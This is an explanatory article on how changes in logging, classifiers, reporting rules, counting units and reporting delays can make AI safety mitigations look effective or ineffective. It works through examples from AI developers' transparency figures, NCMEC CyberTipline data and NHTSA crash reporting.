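# How changes in measurement can fake the effect of AI safety mitigations

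## How a safety figure is made, and how it can fall when harm does not

A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around them, ban accounts and restrict who may use the strongest versions. To find out whether mitigations work, developers and regulators look at figures such as the number of misuse reports, the number of banned accounts, the share of conversations that broke the rules and the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded. If a figure falls after developers introduce a mitigation, people usually conclude that the mitigation worked.

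That conclusion depends on an often unstated assumption that the company produced the figure in the same way before and after the mitigation. The measurement pipeline is the chain of steps between a harmful event and a published figure. Software has to log the event, something has to detect it, and someone has to label it, report it and count it. Companies change these steps all the time, often for good reasons. If they do so around the date of a mitigation, the figure can drop by a third or more even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

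### From a conversation to a number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help plan a violent attack. The conversation enters the record only if the service keeps a log that its safety systems can read. Something must then flag it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools the company uses to do this: classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. User complaints can also flag a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. They may dismiss it, ban the account, or pass the case on for closer investigation, which can end in a call to the police.

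Staff must then finish the case before the cut-off date for the period's figures, or it counts towards a later period. A counting rule determines how much the case adds to the total. For January to June 2025, OpenAI counted 75,027 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes such reports to the police in the United States. This figure is not the number of offenders or offences, because several reports may concern one user or one image, follow-up reports count as well, and a single report may hold many images.

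One case shows how thresholds affect the figures. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account, and the company banned it after human review. The reviewers did not call the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. More than seven months later, Global News reported, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria (O'Leary, 2026). The same account therefore adds a ban but no referral to the 2025 figures, and would add both in 2026. The attacker also had a second account, which was missing from every count because OpenAI found it only after the attacker's name became public.

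A count of reports depends on every stage of the pipeline, but some figures skip stages. A count of bans doesn't need an outside report, though it depends heavily on flagging, review, and what a company is willing to ban people for. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the next six months, a fall of 37%. On its own, that fall is no evidence about misuse, because fewer people may have misused Claude or detection may have missed more of them. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for a six-month period. That doesn't show that misuse grew sixteenfold either, since the stated grounds for a ban had widened in the meantime. The earlier text named only the Usage Policy, and Anthropic (2026) added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions.

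Prevalence is the share of all items or views that violate policy, usually estimated from a labelled random sample. It depends mainly on which logged traffic is sampled and on who or what labels it, and deadlines and duplicate reports hardly affect it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that with events this rare, small differences in method can change the numbers substantially. For example, if 7 users in 10,000 meet the definition, a narrower definition that excludes 3 of them cuts the estimate by 43%.

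An attack success rate is the share of test attempts to obtain harmful output that a grader counts as successful. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. The rate depends on the attacks chosen, the grader and the counting rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the counting rule can change the rate. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98%. The paper describes a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 on the best of 392 responses, while its rival scored 0.31 on a single response. Grader errors can also distort a comparison. In the paper's worked example, two systems with the same true rate of 0.5 score 0.46 and 0.60 because the grader errs differently on each.

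### The arithmetic of a false fall

For a count of reported incidents, the whole pipeline fits on one line:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share logged × share flagged × share reported in time × reports per incident + false positives

Each share is a fraction of what remained after the previous step, and "flagged" means flagged and then upheld on review. False positives are entries in the count that involve no real harm. The line is an accounting identity, so it requires no assumptions about how users behave. A mitigation is supposed to change the first term, and the other terms describe measurement.

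A hypothetical company has 10,000 true incidents a month. It launches a new round of safety training that has no effect, though nobody knows this. In the same month, it starts keeping logs for less time, switches to a classifier that misses more incidents, and develops a review backlog that makes more cases miss the cut-off. For simplicity, there are no false positives in this example.

| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
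|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Share logged | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Share flagged | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Share reported in time | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Reports per incident | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Recorded incidents | 5,400 | 3,305 | 0.61 |

The losses compound, so the figure drops by 39% (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612). None of them looks alarming by itself, and an engineer who came across one might well dismiss it.

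False positives can make the apparent fall smaller or larger. With 600 of them in each month, the total goes from 6,000 to 3,905, a fall of 35%. If the new classifier also cuts them to 200, which is plausible because a classifier's error rates affect both hits and false positives, the fall is 42%. The company's data would then be cleaner in one respect, but its apparent success would be larger with no change in harm.

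### The instrumentation effect

Campbell and Stanley (1963) described this problem in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a handbook chapter for researchers on teaching. They listed eight things that can change results when the treatment has done nothing. One of them is "instrumentation". An instrumentation effect is a change in results caused by a change in the measuring process, such as in the device, the observers or the scorers, and not in the thing measured. They compared it to a spring scale that stretches with use. Their classroom example was essay grading, where standards may drift between the first batch and the second.

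The simplest study design, which measures a group, applies the treatment and measures again, is the most exposed to changes in measurement. Campbell and Stanley included this design as a "bad example", and any claim of the form "reports fell after we launched the filter" relies on it. A teaching handout, Chapman University's *Problems of Internal Invalidity*, imagines a prison warden who starts a new programme and sees the share of prisoners with high morale rise from 40% to 70%. The rise may only mean that the second questionnaire used a lower threshold for "high".

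A randomised control group prevents most of these false effects. If the company above had randomly split its users into two equal halves and given the new training to only one, the decline in logging, flagging and reporting would still have affected everybody. Recorded incidents would have fallen by 39% in each half, from 2,700 to about 1,652. Comparing the halves would correctly show no effect, because the measurement change multiplies both counts by the same factor and so cancels out.

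A change in measurement cancels out only if it is the same on both sides, so the protection is large but not complete. Campbell and Stanley worried particularly about human observers. They wanted each observer to cover both groups without knowing who had received the treatment, because that knowledge could bias the ratings. Knowing that a conversation came from the new, supposedly safer model could bias a reviewer in the same way.

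### Why a shared date is the worst case

Most AI mitigations go out to everyone at once, without an untreated comparison group (a holdout), so analysts must rely mostly on timing. If the company changes its classifier in March and launches the mitigation in June, monthly counts may show two separate steps that the analyst can examine individually. If both happen in June, their effects are combined in one step, and timing can't separate them.

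The size of that step is the product of two unknowns, the effect on harm and the effect on measurement. A ratio of 0.61 could mean that the mitigation did nothing and the pipeline now misses 39% of what it used to record, that the mitigation removed 28% of the harm and the pipeline misses 15%, or even that harm rose 20% and the pipeline misses about half. Even ten more years of monthly counts would not separate the two effects, because every later month contains the same product. The analyst needs information from outside the series, such as the old records scored again by the new classifier.

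### Why the two changes arrive together

Measurement changes tend to coincide with policy changes, so this problem is more common than it would be if they fell on random dates. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, an article on how governments might test their own policies, observed that the "new broom" who introduces abrupt policy changes is "apt to reform the record keeping too". AI developers have at least as much reason to change policy and measurement together.

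The same people are often responsible for both. Anthropic describes a single Safeguards team that develops usage policies, influences model training, tests for harmful outputs, enforces the rules in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse. Anthropic also says in its voluntary commitments that it regularly updates both its policy and its classifiers in response to how people use the models. This is sensible, because a team that learns of a new kind of abuse should train the model to refuse it and the classifier to detect it. The team has little reason to delay one of these changes by a quarter just to keep the time series clean.

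A single incident can also prompt changes at every stage. In the letter after Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary committed OpenAI to work on how its models calm users in distress, how it detects banned users who return, and its criteria for calling the police, and to periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. Only the first commitment is purely about model behavior; the others also change what the company will detect and record. OpenAI made some of the changes "several months" before the letter, but it had not answered Global News' question about exactly when by the time the outlet published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. An outsider with a chart of police referrals would not know where to mark the changes.

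The same classifier may both block harmful answers and count them. Retraining it then changes both the mitigation and the measurement at the same time. It also neither blocks nor counts the harmful answers it fails to recognise.

Using the same definitions to train and test a model can have a milder version of the same effect. OpenAI's 2025 post on sensitive conversations describes detailed guides to good and bad responses, called taxonomies, which the company uses both to teach the model and to track how well it does. By that standard, the updated GPT-5 gave undesired responses 65% to 80% less often. The tests were also new, and OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to an addendum to the model's system card (its published safety documentation). An old model is bound to do badly on tests built from its own failures, so a new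 model that failed in different places would look better on them even if it was no safer overall.

Still, the improvement was probably real. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, and standards are much less likely to drift when one group of raters compares two models. The size of the improvement is harder to determine, because the clinicians' baseline was a different model and OpenAI cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. The same pattern recurs in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which says that the company updated model policies and training together and reports gains of 16% to 52% on internal tests designed for the purpose.

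### Hidden successes and invented failures

Changes in measurement can also hide a mitigation's real benefit. If a mitigation halves the true incidents while a better classifier doubles the share flagged, the count stays flat and the mitigation looks useless. Sometimes the mitigation itself distorts the measurement. Campbell's main case was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut in the 1950s. Slower cars burn less fuel per mile, so officials who estimated total mileage from fuel use with a fixed figure for miles per gallon would have underestimated how far people drove, and deaths per mile would have come out too high. The more the crackdown slowed traffic, the more this error would have hidden its benefit.

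Changes in measurement can also make an intervention appear to fail. James Madison University's *Threats to Validity* gives an example in which essay raters grow stricter over a month, so a course in ethical reasoning appears to have made students worse. Campbell describes a larger case. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty larceny rose sharply. Wilson had predicted this because the reform also changed record-keeping, and officers began recording complaints they used to leave out. Recorded homicides, which are much harder to leave out, barely changed.

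AI developers' child-safety counts can be misread in the same way. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, when it described its method as hash-matching against known material. It reported 5,005 in the second half, when the description also mentioned detection classifiers. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic split its total by method, and hash-matching accounted for 84% of the reports, against 13% for the classifier that looks for previously unknown material. Unless the mix was very different six months earlier, most of the eightfold rise in 2025 came from something other than the new classifiers, perhaps more users or wider scanning, but the published totals don't show which.

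## Changes in what must be reported and how reports are counted

A company's own tools determine most of the terms in the formula for recorded incidents, but outside rules also affect them. A change to a law or a regulator's form can alter the number of reports by changing who has to report, how severe an incident must be to require a report, which category it falls into, or what counts as one unit. Any of these changes can shift the count for a whole industry on a single day.

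Suppose a regulator keeps a register of harmful incidents involving chatbots and receives 1,000 reports a year. The regulator then revises its rules, while the number of incidents stays the same.

| Lever | Change in the rule | Reports per year |
|---|---|---|
| | Old rules | 1,000 |
| Who must report | Small developers, who filed 10% of reports, become exempt | 900 |
| Severity threshold | Incidents with only minor harm, 40% of the rest, no longer qualify | 540 |
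| Category boundary | Image-editing apps, 20% of the rest, move to another register | 432 |
| Unit counted | One report per incident replaces one per company involved (four reports for every three incidents) | 324 |

The final count is 68% lower. If a new safety standard for chatbots took effect in the same year, it would seem to have prevented about two-thirds of the harm. Each of these changes in reporting and counting rules can also raise the count.

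### How child-safety reports fell by 43%

The best-documented case is the CyberTipline, NCMEC's service for receiving reports of child sexual exploitation. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) explains that American companies must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) there once they become aware of it, but have no duty to look for it. NCMEC (2025) announced that reports fell 43%, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024.

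Much of the fall came from a change in what counts as one report. In 2024 NCMEC added a feature that lets large platforms "bundle" related reports. When many users share an illegal image that has spread as a viral meme, a platform can now send one report, or a few, instead of a separate report for each case. The bundled report still contains information on every user and incident, so the total falls without the police losing any information.

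NCMEC also calculated that the 2024 reports contained 29.2 million separate incidents, which is 19% below the number of reports in 2023. Bundling therefore explains 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop in reports, a little over half. In the formula, incidents fell to 0.81 of their earlier level and reports per incident fell to 0.70, and 0.81 × 0.70 gives the 0.57 in the headline total. The calculation treats each 2023 report as one incident, which is only roughly right.

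That leaves 7 million incidents. NCMEC thinks the most likely cause was end-to-end encryption at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, rather than an end to the crimes. This encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the platform can't scan it and doesn't become aware of anything it would have to report. NCMEC's public announcement was less specific and listed encryption alongside a decrease in submissions from some companies.

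The explanation is plausible because one company dominates the data. According to Grimm, Meta filed more than 84% of all CyberTipline reports in every year since 2019. For 2023 that would be at least 30 million, so a drop of less than a quarter in Meta's incidents would account for the whole remainder. But this shows only that Meta could have caused the fall. Encryption, weaker detection and a real decline in abuse would all lower a national total, so the total alone can't distinguish them. Meta's counts for each messaging service before and after it switched encryption on would be much better evidence.

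Anyone who launched a mitigation in early 2024 could have cited the industry-wide 43% fall as evidence that it worked. After correcting for bundling, they could still have cited a 19% fall. That figure would look more trustworthy because it had been adjusted, but correcting for bundling doesn't remove the effects of other changes in measurement.

### A law that pushed the count up

Two categories of report grew very fast while the total was falling. The REPORT Act, a US law enacted in 2024, requires companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking in the same way as CSAM. Trafficking reports rose by 55% in 2024, which NCMEC called potentially an early result of the Act. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a further 323% rise in trafficking reports and a 158% rise in enticement reports, and links both to the Act. Over the two years, trafficking reports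 increased to about 6.6 times their original number.

The law could have produced the entire 323% rise on its own, even if the true amount of trafficking didn't change in 2025. Assuming each incident led to at most one report, this would happen if companies went from reporting 10% of incidents to reporting 42%. If they were already reporting more than about 24%, the law can't explain the whole rise, because the share would have to pass 100%. Nobody knows what share they were reporting before. NCMEC thinks that the earlier numbers were far too low and that it is only now "starting to see a more realistic reflection" of the problem.

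There is some evidence that the law does not explain the whole rise. The Act's requirements apply to companies, not victims, yet the CyberTipline received more than 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as the year before. However, these reports cover every kind of exploitation, and they may have increased because more victims had heard of the service.

A platform that introduced protections against grooming in 2025 might well have seen its reports of enticement double because of the new legal duty to report, making the protections look ineffective even if they worked. The opposite mistake may follow a few years later. Companies have good reason to report anything doubtful while the duty is new, and if they become more selective with experience, the count will fall from a peak that the law created. A mitigation introduced around that time could be wrongly credited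 with the decline.

### What the "Generative AI" box counted

The CyberTipline's figures on generative AI already contain an artificial peak of this kind. NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 came from Amazon's AI division, which submitted 1.1 million reports from checks of the data Amazon uses to train its models.

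The misunderstanding arose from a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. According to the technical documentation, companies should tick it for files they believe are AI-made. In practice, they also ticked it when a user typed a prompt asking for CSAM, when someone uploaded a known image to a chatbot, and when an old image of a real child turned up in training data. In July 2025, the *New York Times* cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Six months later, Bloomberg established that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned its training data for known CSAM and had deliberately set the matching threshold so low that a high percentage of the hits were false.

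Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, blamed the form as well as Amazon in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She had interviewed NCMEC staff in February 2025 and found they already knew that companies meant different things when they ticked the form's AI box. With a single box, a known image in a training set looks the same as a newly generated one unless the company adds an explanation, which is unlikely when it files hundreds of thousands of reports automatically. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to correct the public record and redesign the form so that a company could state what role AI had played.

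NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year modernisation that would allow more detailed reporting. It also said that companies decide almost entirely what to include, so the usefulness of even the best form would depend on their answers. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, and NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before.

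Both sides have a point. A finer set of boxes would have made an honest answer easy to give, and it would have achieved little if Amazon had left them blank. NCMEC has since sorted the reports from other sources by hand or by some similar effort, with mixed success:

| Reports in 2025 with a link to generative AI, excluding Amazon's 1.1 million | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altering or engaging with a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
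| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000. Some of the 67,000 reports from 2024 may also have come from Amazon, since its AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year. Without Amazon's reports in either year, the increase is between fivefold and ninefold, rather than 22-fold. That is still steep, and part of it is probably a real rise in misuse.

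Now suppose that Amazon stops ticking the box, or that NCMEC gives training-data scans a category of their own. The count drops from 1.5 million to 0.4 million, a fall of about 73%, and not one person has behaved differently. (With the 330,000 from the table in place of the rounded 0.4 million, the fall is 78%.)

Even an effective mitigation would barely change the total. Preventing all 7,000 cases in which users generated or possessed AI-made CSAM would lower the total of 1.5 million by about half a percent.

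The same form also leads to undercounting of AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. Companies had marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, although the form had offered that option since October 2023. If companies labeled files as thoroughly as NCMEC does, the number of marked files could rise fourteenfold with no new abuse. The series therefore contains a large overcount from one company and a large undercount from nearly all the others, and either error could shrink at any time.

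The correction may have started in early 2026, when NCMEC saw "significant reporting improvements" from Amazon's AI division, the AI developer xAI and the dating app Grindr. Amazon could continue to send the same number of reports with more detail, so the total may not fall. But any comparison of the 2026 and 2025 totals should first establish what happened to the 1.1 million reports.

Amazon's scans also affect the total number of reports, which rose only slightly because several large changes mostly offset each other. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, 0.8 million more than in 2024. Amazon's AI division added roughly 1.1 million and enticement reports added about 0.9 million, so all other reports must have fallen by more than a million. Some of that drop could be due to further bundling or encryption, and some could be a real improvement.

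### A new threshold for crashes of automated vehicles

The CyberTipline publishes no measure of how much activity it covers, so analysts can't turn its counts into rates. The data on automated driving are somewhat better. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules from 16 June 2025, using all four levers at once. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) and *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which the agency prepared to get the order's paperwork renewed, describe the old and new versions.

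| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | About 114 named companies | 106 named companies, as of May 2026 |
| Severity, for crashes without serious consequences | Any property damage | Damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle |
| Category: urgent crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | Any crash that involved such a person | Only crashes in which a vehicle struck the person |
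| Unit | A report from every company responsible for the vehicle | One report per crash, unless companies have different facts |
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |

NHTSA had reasons for these changes. Its investigators rarely learned anything from minor bumps, and duplicate reports sometimes confused them about whether a crash was new. The longer deadline affects when a crash enters the data more than whether it does. In its statement *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but objected that it no longer required some reports and did little about companies that underreport.

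Counting incidents instead of reports can lower the total substantially. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, 42% fewer. Many of the extra records were updates. Others were duplicates from two companies reporting the same crash. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, and Transdev, a contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers, reported the same crashes as Waymo. Anyone who counts rows in the file will see an apparent improvement when such duplicates disappear, even if the number of crashes stays the same.

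Under the damage threshold, a company no longer reports a crash in which another driver rolls gently into its stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage, but it still reports the crash if the robotaxi rolls gently into the other car. NHTSA intended this difference to filter out crashes in which someone else hit a stopped vehicle, which used to be very common. In an NHTSA presentation, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) reviewed 1,493 crashes up to June 2025 and found that the automated vehicle had been stationary in about 60% of those with the system engaged. In rear-end crashes, it was the vehicle in front 97% of the time. After the change, the robotaxi should be the striking vehicle in a higher share of the remaining reports, and a careless reader might conclude that the software had got worse.

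The number of reports did not fall in absolute terms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 537 incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, even though the stricter threshold applied in the second half of 2025. Wiacek counted 434 crashes of light vehicles by June of that year, so the second half probably had at least as many as the first. The fleets were driving far more, and the extra miles outweighed any effect of the rule.

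Rates per mile are more informative, and Waymo, the largest operator, publishes its mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, identified 455 distinct crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles on public roads from 2021 to 2024. Waymo drove about 56.7 million miles without a human driver over roughly that period, so the rate was about 8 crashes per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, or 5.6 per million, which is about 30% lower. Jang filters the records more strictly, so a consistent count might show a larger fall.

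The new threshold may not explain the 30%, because the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment, which the threshold didn't affect, fell by about half. Companies had to report every such crash both before and after the amendment, and Waymo (2025) said in the release notes for its safety data that it expected no effect on its airbag and injury figures. An older calculation on Waymo's safety page gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 the total had reached about 80 in 271.3 million miles. The later 200 million miles, most of them after the amendment, had about 46 such crashes, or 0.23 per million.

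The rate of airbag crashes thus fell by about half, more than the 30% fall in the rate of all reported crashes. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at a constant rate about 21 of the 80 crashes would have happened in the first 71.1 million miles, but 34 did. Around the time of the rule, either Waymo's driving improved or its miles became easier, for example because it expanded to new cities. The rule therefore can't be the only cause of the 30% fall, which might have happened even without it.

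A second check compares the mix of severe and minor crashes. If the amendment removed many minor ones, severe crashes should make up a larger share of the rest. Jang gives the number of severe crashes for 2021 to 2024 and for the whole period up to August 2026, and subtraction yields the figures for 2025 and 2026. The answer depends heavily on the definition of "severe":

| Definition of a severe crash | Share, 2021–2024 | Share, January 2025–August 2026 | Implied cut in reports |
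|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, airbag or any vehicle towed | 29% (243 of 828) | 50% (809 of 1,622) | 41% |
| Injury, airbag or the other party's vehicle towed | 14% (119 of 828) | 16% (265 of 1,622) | 12% |
| Injury or airbag only | 12% (103 of 828) | 13% (216 of 1,622) | 7% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the true mix of crashes stayed the same, so any rise in the severe share comes from missing minor reports. Under the first definition, the amendment seems to have removed two-fifths of all reports. But towing is a poor sign of severity for these vehicles because, as Jang points out, an operator will send a tow truck for any robotaxi that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. Only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed one in 159. The increase from 29% to 50% largely reflects how companies recover their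 cars.

Without the tows, the implied cut is 7%, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few severe crashes. The 7% figure is probably too low, because the later period includes more than five months under the old rules and the earlier period includes Cruise, whose reported crashes tended to be more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes might have warranted a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise's departure would have lowered the severe share and hidden part of the rule's effect.

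A modest effect would not be surprising, though, because robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so even a light knock may cause more than $1,000 of damage and remain reportable. A threshold closer to the one people apply to ordinary cars would have removed many more reports. Teoh and colleagues assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not been a robotaxi. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of crashes, so that standard would have removed 78% of the reports.

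The public data clearly show that the rule changed, but its effect on the count is uncertain, anywhere from a few percent to perhaps a quarter. For anyone evaluating a software update from the summer of 2025, that uncertainty is as large as many real improvements would be.

NHTSA and Waymo handled the break in series well. Waymo stated that its property-damage figures from before and after the amendment were not directly comparable, and it stopped comparing that type of crash with human drivers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, offers separate files for the periods before and after 16 June 2025. There is also a smaller break in the page's charts, which used to select crashes by the equipment in the car and now select them by the system that was engaged. NHTSA declined commenters' proposals to change the 30-second window, partly because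 a change would make it difficult to compare trends with earlier versions of the order. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could cause another break.

### New reporting duties for AI developers

AI developers are now acquiring similar reporting duties, with start dates known in advance. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, also include a reporting duty, but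 the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. The California and EU laws define an incident differently, so an event may count under one but not the other. The first years of reports under each law will mostly reflect companies learning what to report, as happened with the REPORT Act. To show the effect of a mitigation launched near one of these dates, a developer will need its own count of incidents, made in a way that the law didn't change.

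## Delays between an incident, its detection and its report

Even if nobody changes the reporting rules, the newest months of an incident series usually look the safest. Some incidents from those months are still waiting for a reviewer, or the victim hasn't complained yet, or no journalist has found the story. The reporting delay is the time between an incident and its appearance in the data. It determines the "share reported in time" in the formula for recorded incidents, and that share depends on how old the incidents are when somebody counts them:

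expected count now = true incidents × F(d)

Here d is the number of months since the month of the incident, and F(d) is the share of incidents that enter the data within d months.

Suppose 100 incidents happen every month. The data include 30% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 60% one month later, 80% after two months and 100% after three. On 1 April a company launches a mitigation that does nothing. An analyst's chart on 30 June shows 100 incidents each for January, February and March, but 80 for April, 60 for May and 30 for June. The average for the last three months is 57, so the mitigation seems to have cut incidents by 43%.

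By the end of September, the counts for April to June will have risen to 100 each, and July to September will show 80, 60 and 30. The fall always appears in the most recent months, so the company's latest launch always appears to have caused it. Comparing longer periods makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. An analyst who compared two calendar years on 31 December would find the newer one 11% lower.

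A delay can create a false trend even when nothing about the measurement changes. In this example the delay is stable, but incidents from the later period have had less time to be detected and reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* favors trends over absolute numbers because trends are more robust when reporting biases are stable. That is usually good advice, but it doesn't prevent this error.

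### Three dates for one incident

An incident has a date of occurrence, a date of detection and a date of report. The analyst's chart counts incidents by date of occurrence. Counting by date of report would have shown no effect, because 100 reports arrive every month. Of the reports that arrive in June, for example, 30 concern incidents from June, 30 from May, 20 from April and 20 from March.

Counting incidents by date of report understates the effect of a mitigation that works, because reports of incidents from before the mitigation keep arriving for months. The table compares April to June with January to March, using the figures available on 30 June.

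| | Mitigation does nothing | Mitigation halves incidents |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0% | −50% |
| Counted by date of occurrence | −43% | −72% |
| Counted by date of report | 0% | −28% |

Both methods eventually show the correct 50% fall. The number of monthly reports settles at 50 in July, and the count by date of occurrence is correct by the end of September. The count by date of report also dips when the people who process reports fall behind, and jumps when they catch up.

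Companies usually count banned accounts by the date of detection, or a date soon after it. The newest months are therefore nearly complete, since an account detected later is counted in a later month. But if a company runs a new classifier over a year of old conversations, a year of missed incidents may be counted in a single month. That spike will make a mitigation launched the same month look like a failure and one launched the next month look like a success.

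Epidemiologists also have to choose which date to count cases by. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) explains that counts by date of symptom onset are too low in real time, while using counts by date of report means working backwards through long delays that are hard to estimate. *An application of nowcasting methods*, on norovirus in England, uses the date a patient gave a specimen, because the national database doesn't record when symptoms began. For AI misuse, the date of detection is often the closest available substitute for the start date, since the company may never learn when a user's harmful project began.

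### Equal follow-up time

The simplest remedy is to count each period's incidents equally long after the period ends. In the example, the data on 31 March showed 80, 60 and 30 incidents for the months of the first quarter, or 170 in total. The data on 30 June also showed 170 for the second quarter, so the false fall disappears. Alternatively, the analyst can count only incidents that entered the data within a fixed time of happening, such as one month, and leave out any month too recent for that time to have passed.

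Both versions require a record of when each incident entered the data, and many databases don't keep one. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which records political violence, attaches a timestamp to each event but overwrites it whenever an editor changes the entry. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) therefore downloaded the whole database every Sunday for eleven months and noted when each African event first appeared. Their download of 30 June 2024 contained 445 events for the week that began on 17 June, and by December the count for that week had risen to 870.

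The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories, is easier to use in this respect. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it has separate fields for the dates of the incident, the news report and the report's submission to the database. Its totals still change after publication, including those for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). An analyst who compares this year's download with a figure from an article published last year is comparing periods with different follow-up times.

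### The reporting triangle and nowcasting

Equal follow-up time throws away information, because it ignores every report that arrived after the cut-off. A reporting triangle keeps all of them. It is a table with a row for each month of occurrence and a column for each length of delay. On 30 June, the example looks like this:

| Month of incident | Reported in the same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Total so far |
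|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| February | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| March | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| April | 30 | 30 | 20 | – | 80 |
| May | 30 | 30 | – | – | 60 |
| June | 30 | – | – | – | 30 |

The dashes mark reports that haven't had time to arrive. Insurers have long used such tables because they must set aside money for accidents that have happened but nobody has claimed for yet. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) applies the idea to disease, where the missing cells represent cases that have "occurred" but are "not-yet-reported".

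Nowcasting estimates the missing cells. The simplest method calculates F(d) from the complete rows, where 30 of 100 incidents are reported in the same month, 60 within one month and 80 within two. It then divides each incomplete total by the matching share, which gives 80 ÷ 0.8 for April, 60 ÷ 0.6 for May and 30 ÷ 0.3 for June. All three estimates are 100, so the mitigation no longer appears to have reduced incidents.

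The correction is least precise for the newest month, which is often the one people care about most. Dividing by 0.3 more than triples any random variation. If incidents occur independently, chance alone will put the corrected figure for June between about 64 and 136 in 95% of cases. A real improvement of 20% would be too small to distinguish from chance in that month, though it might be clear by August.

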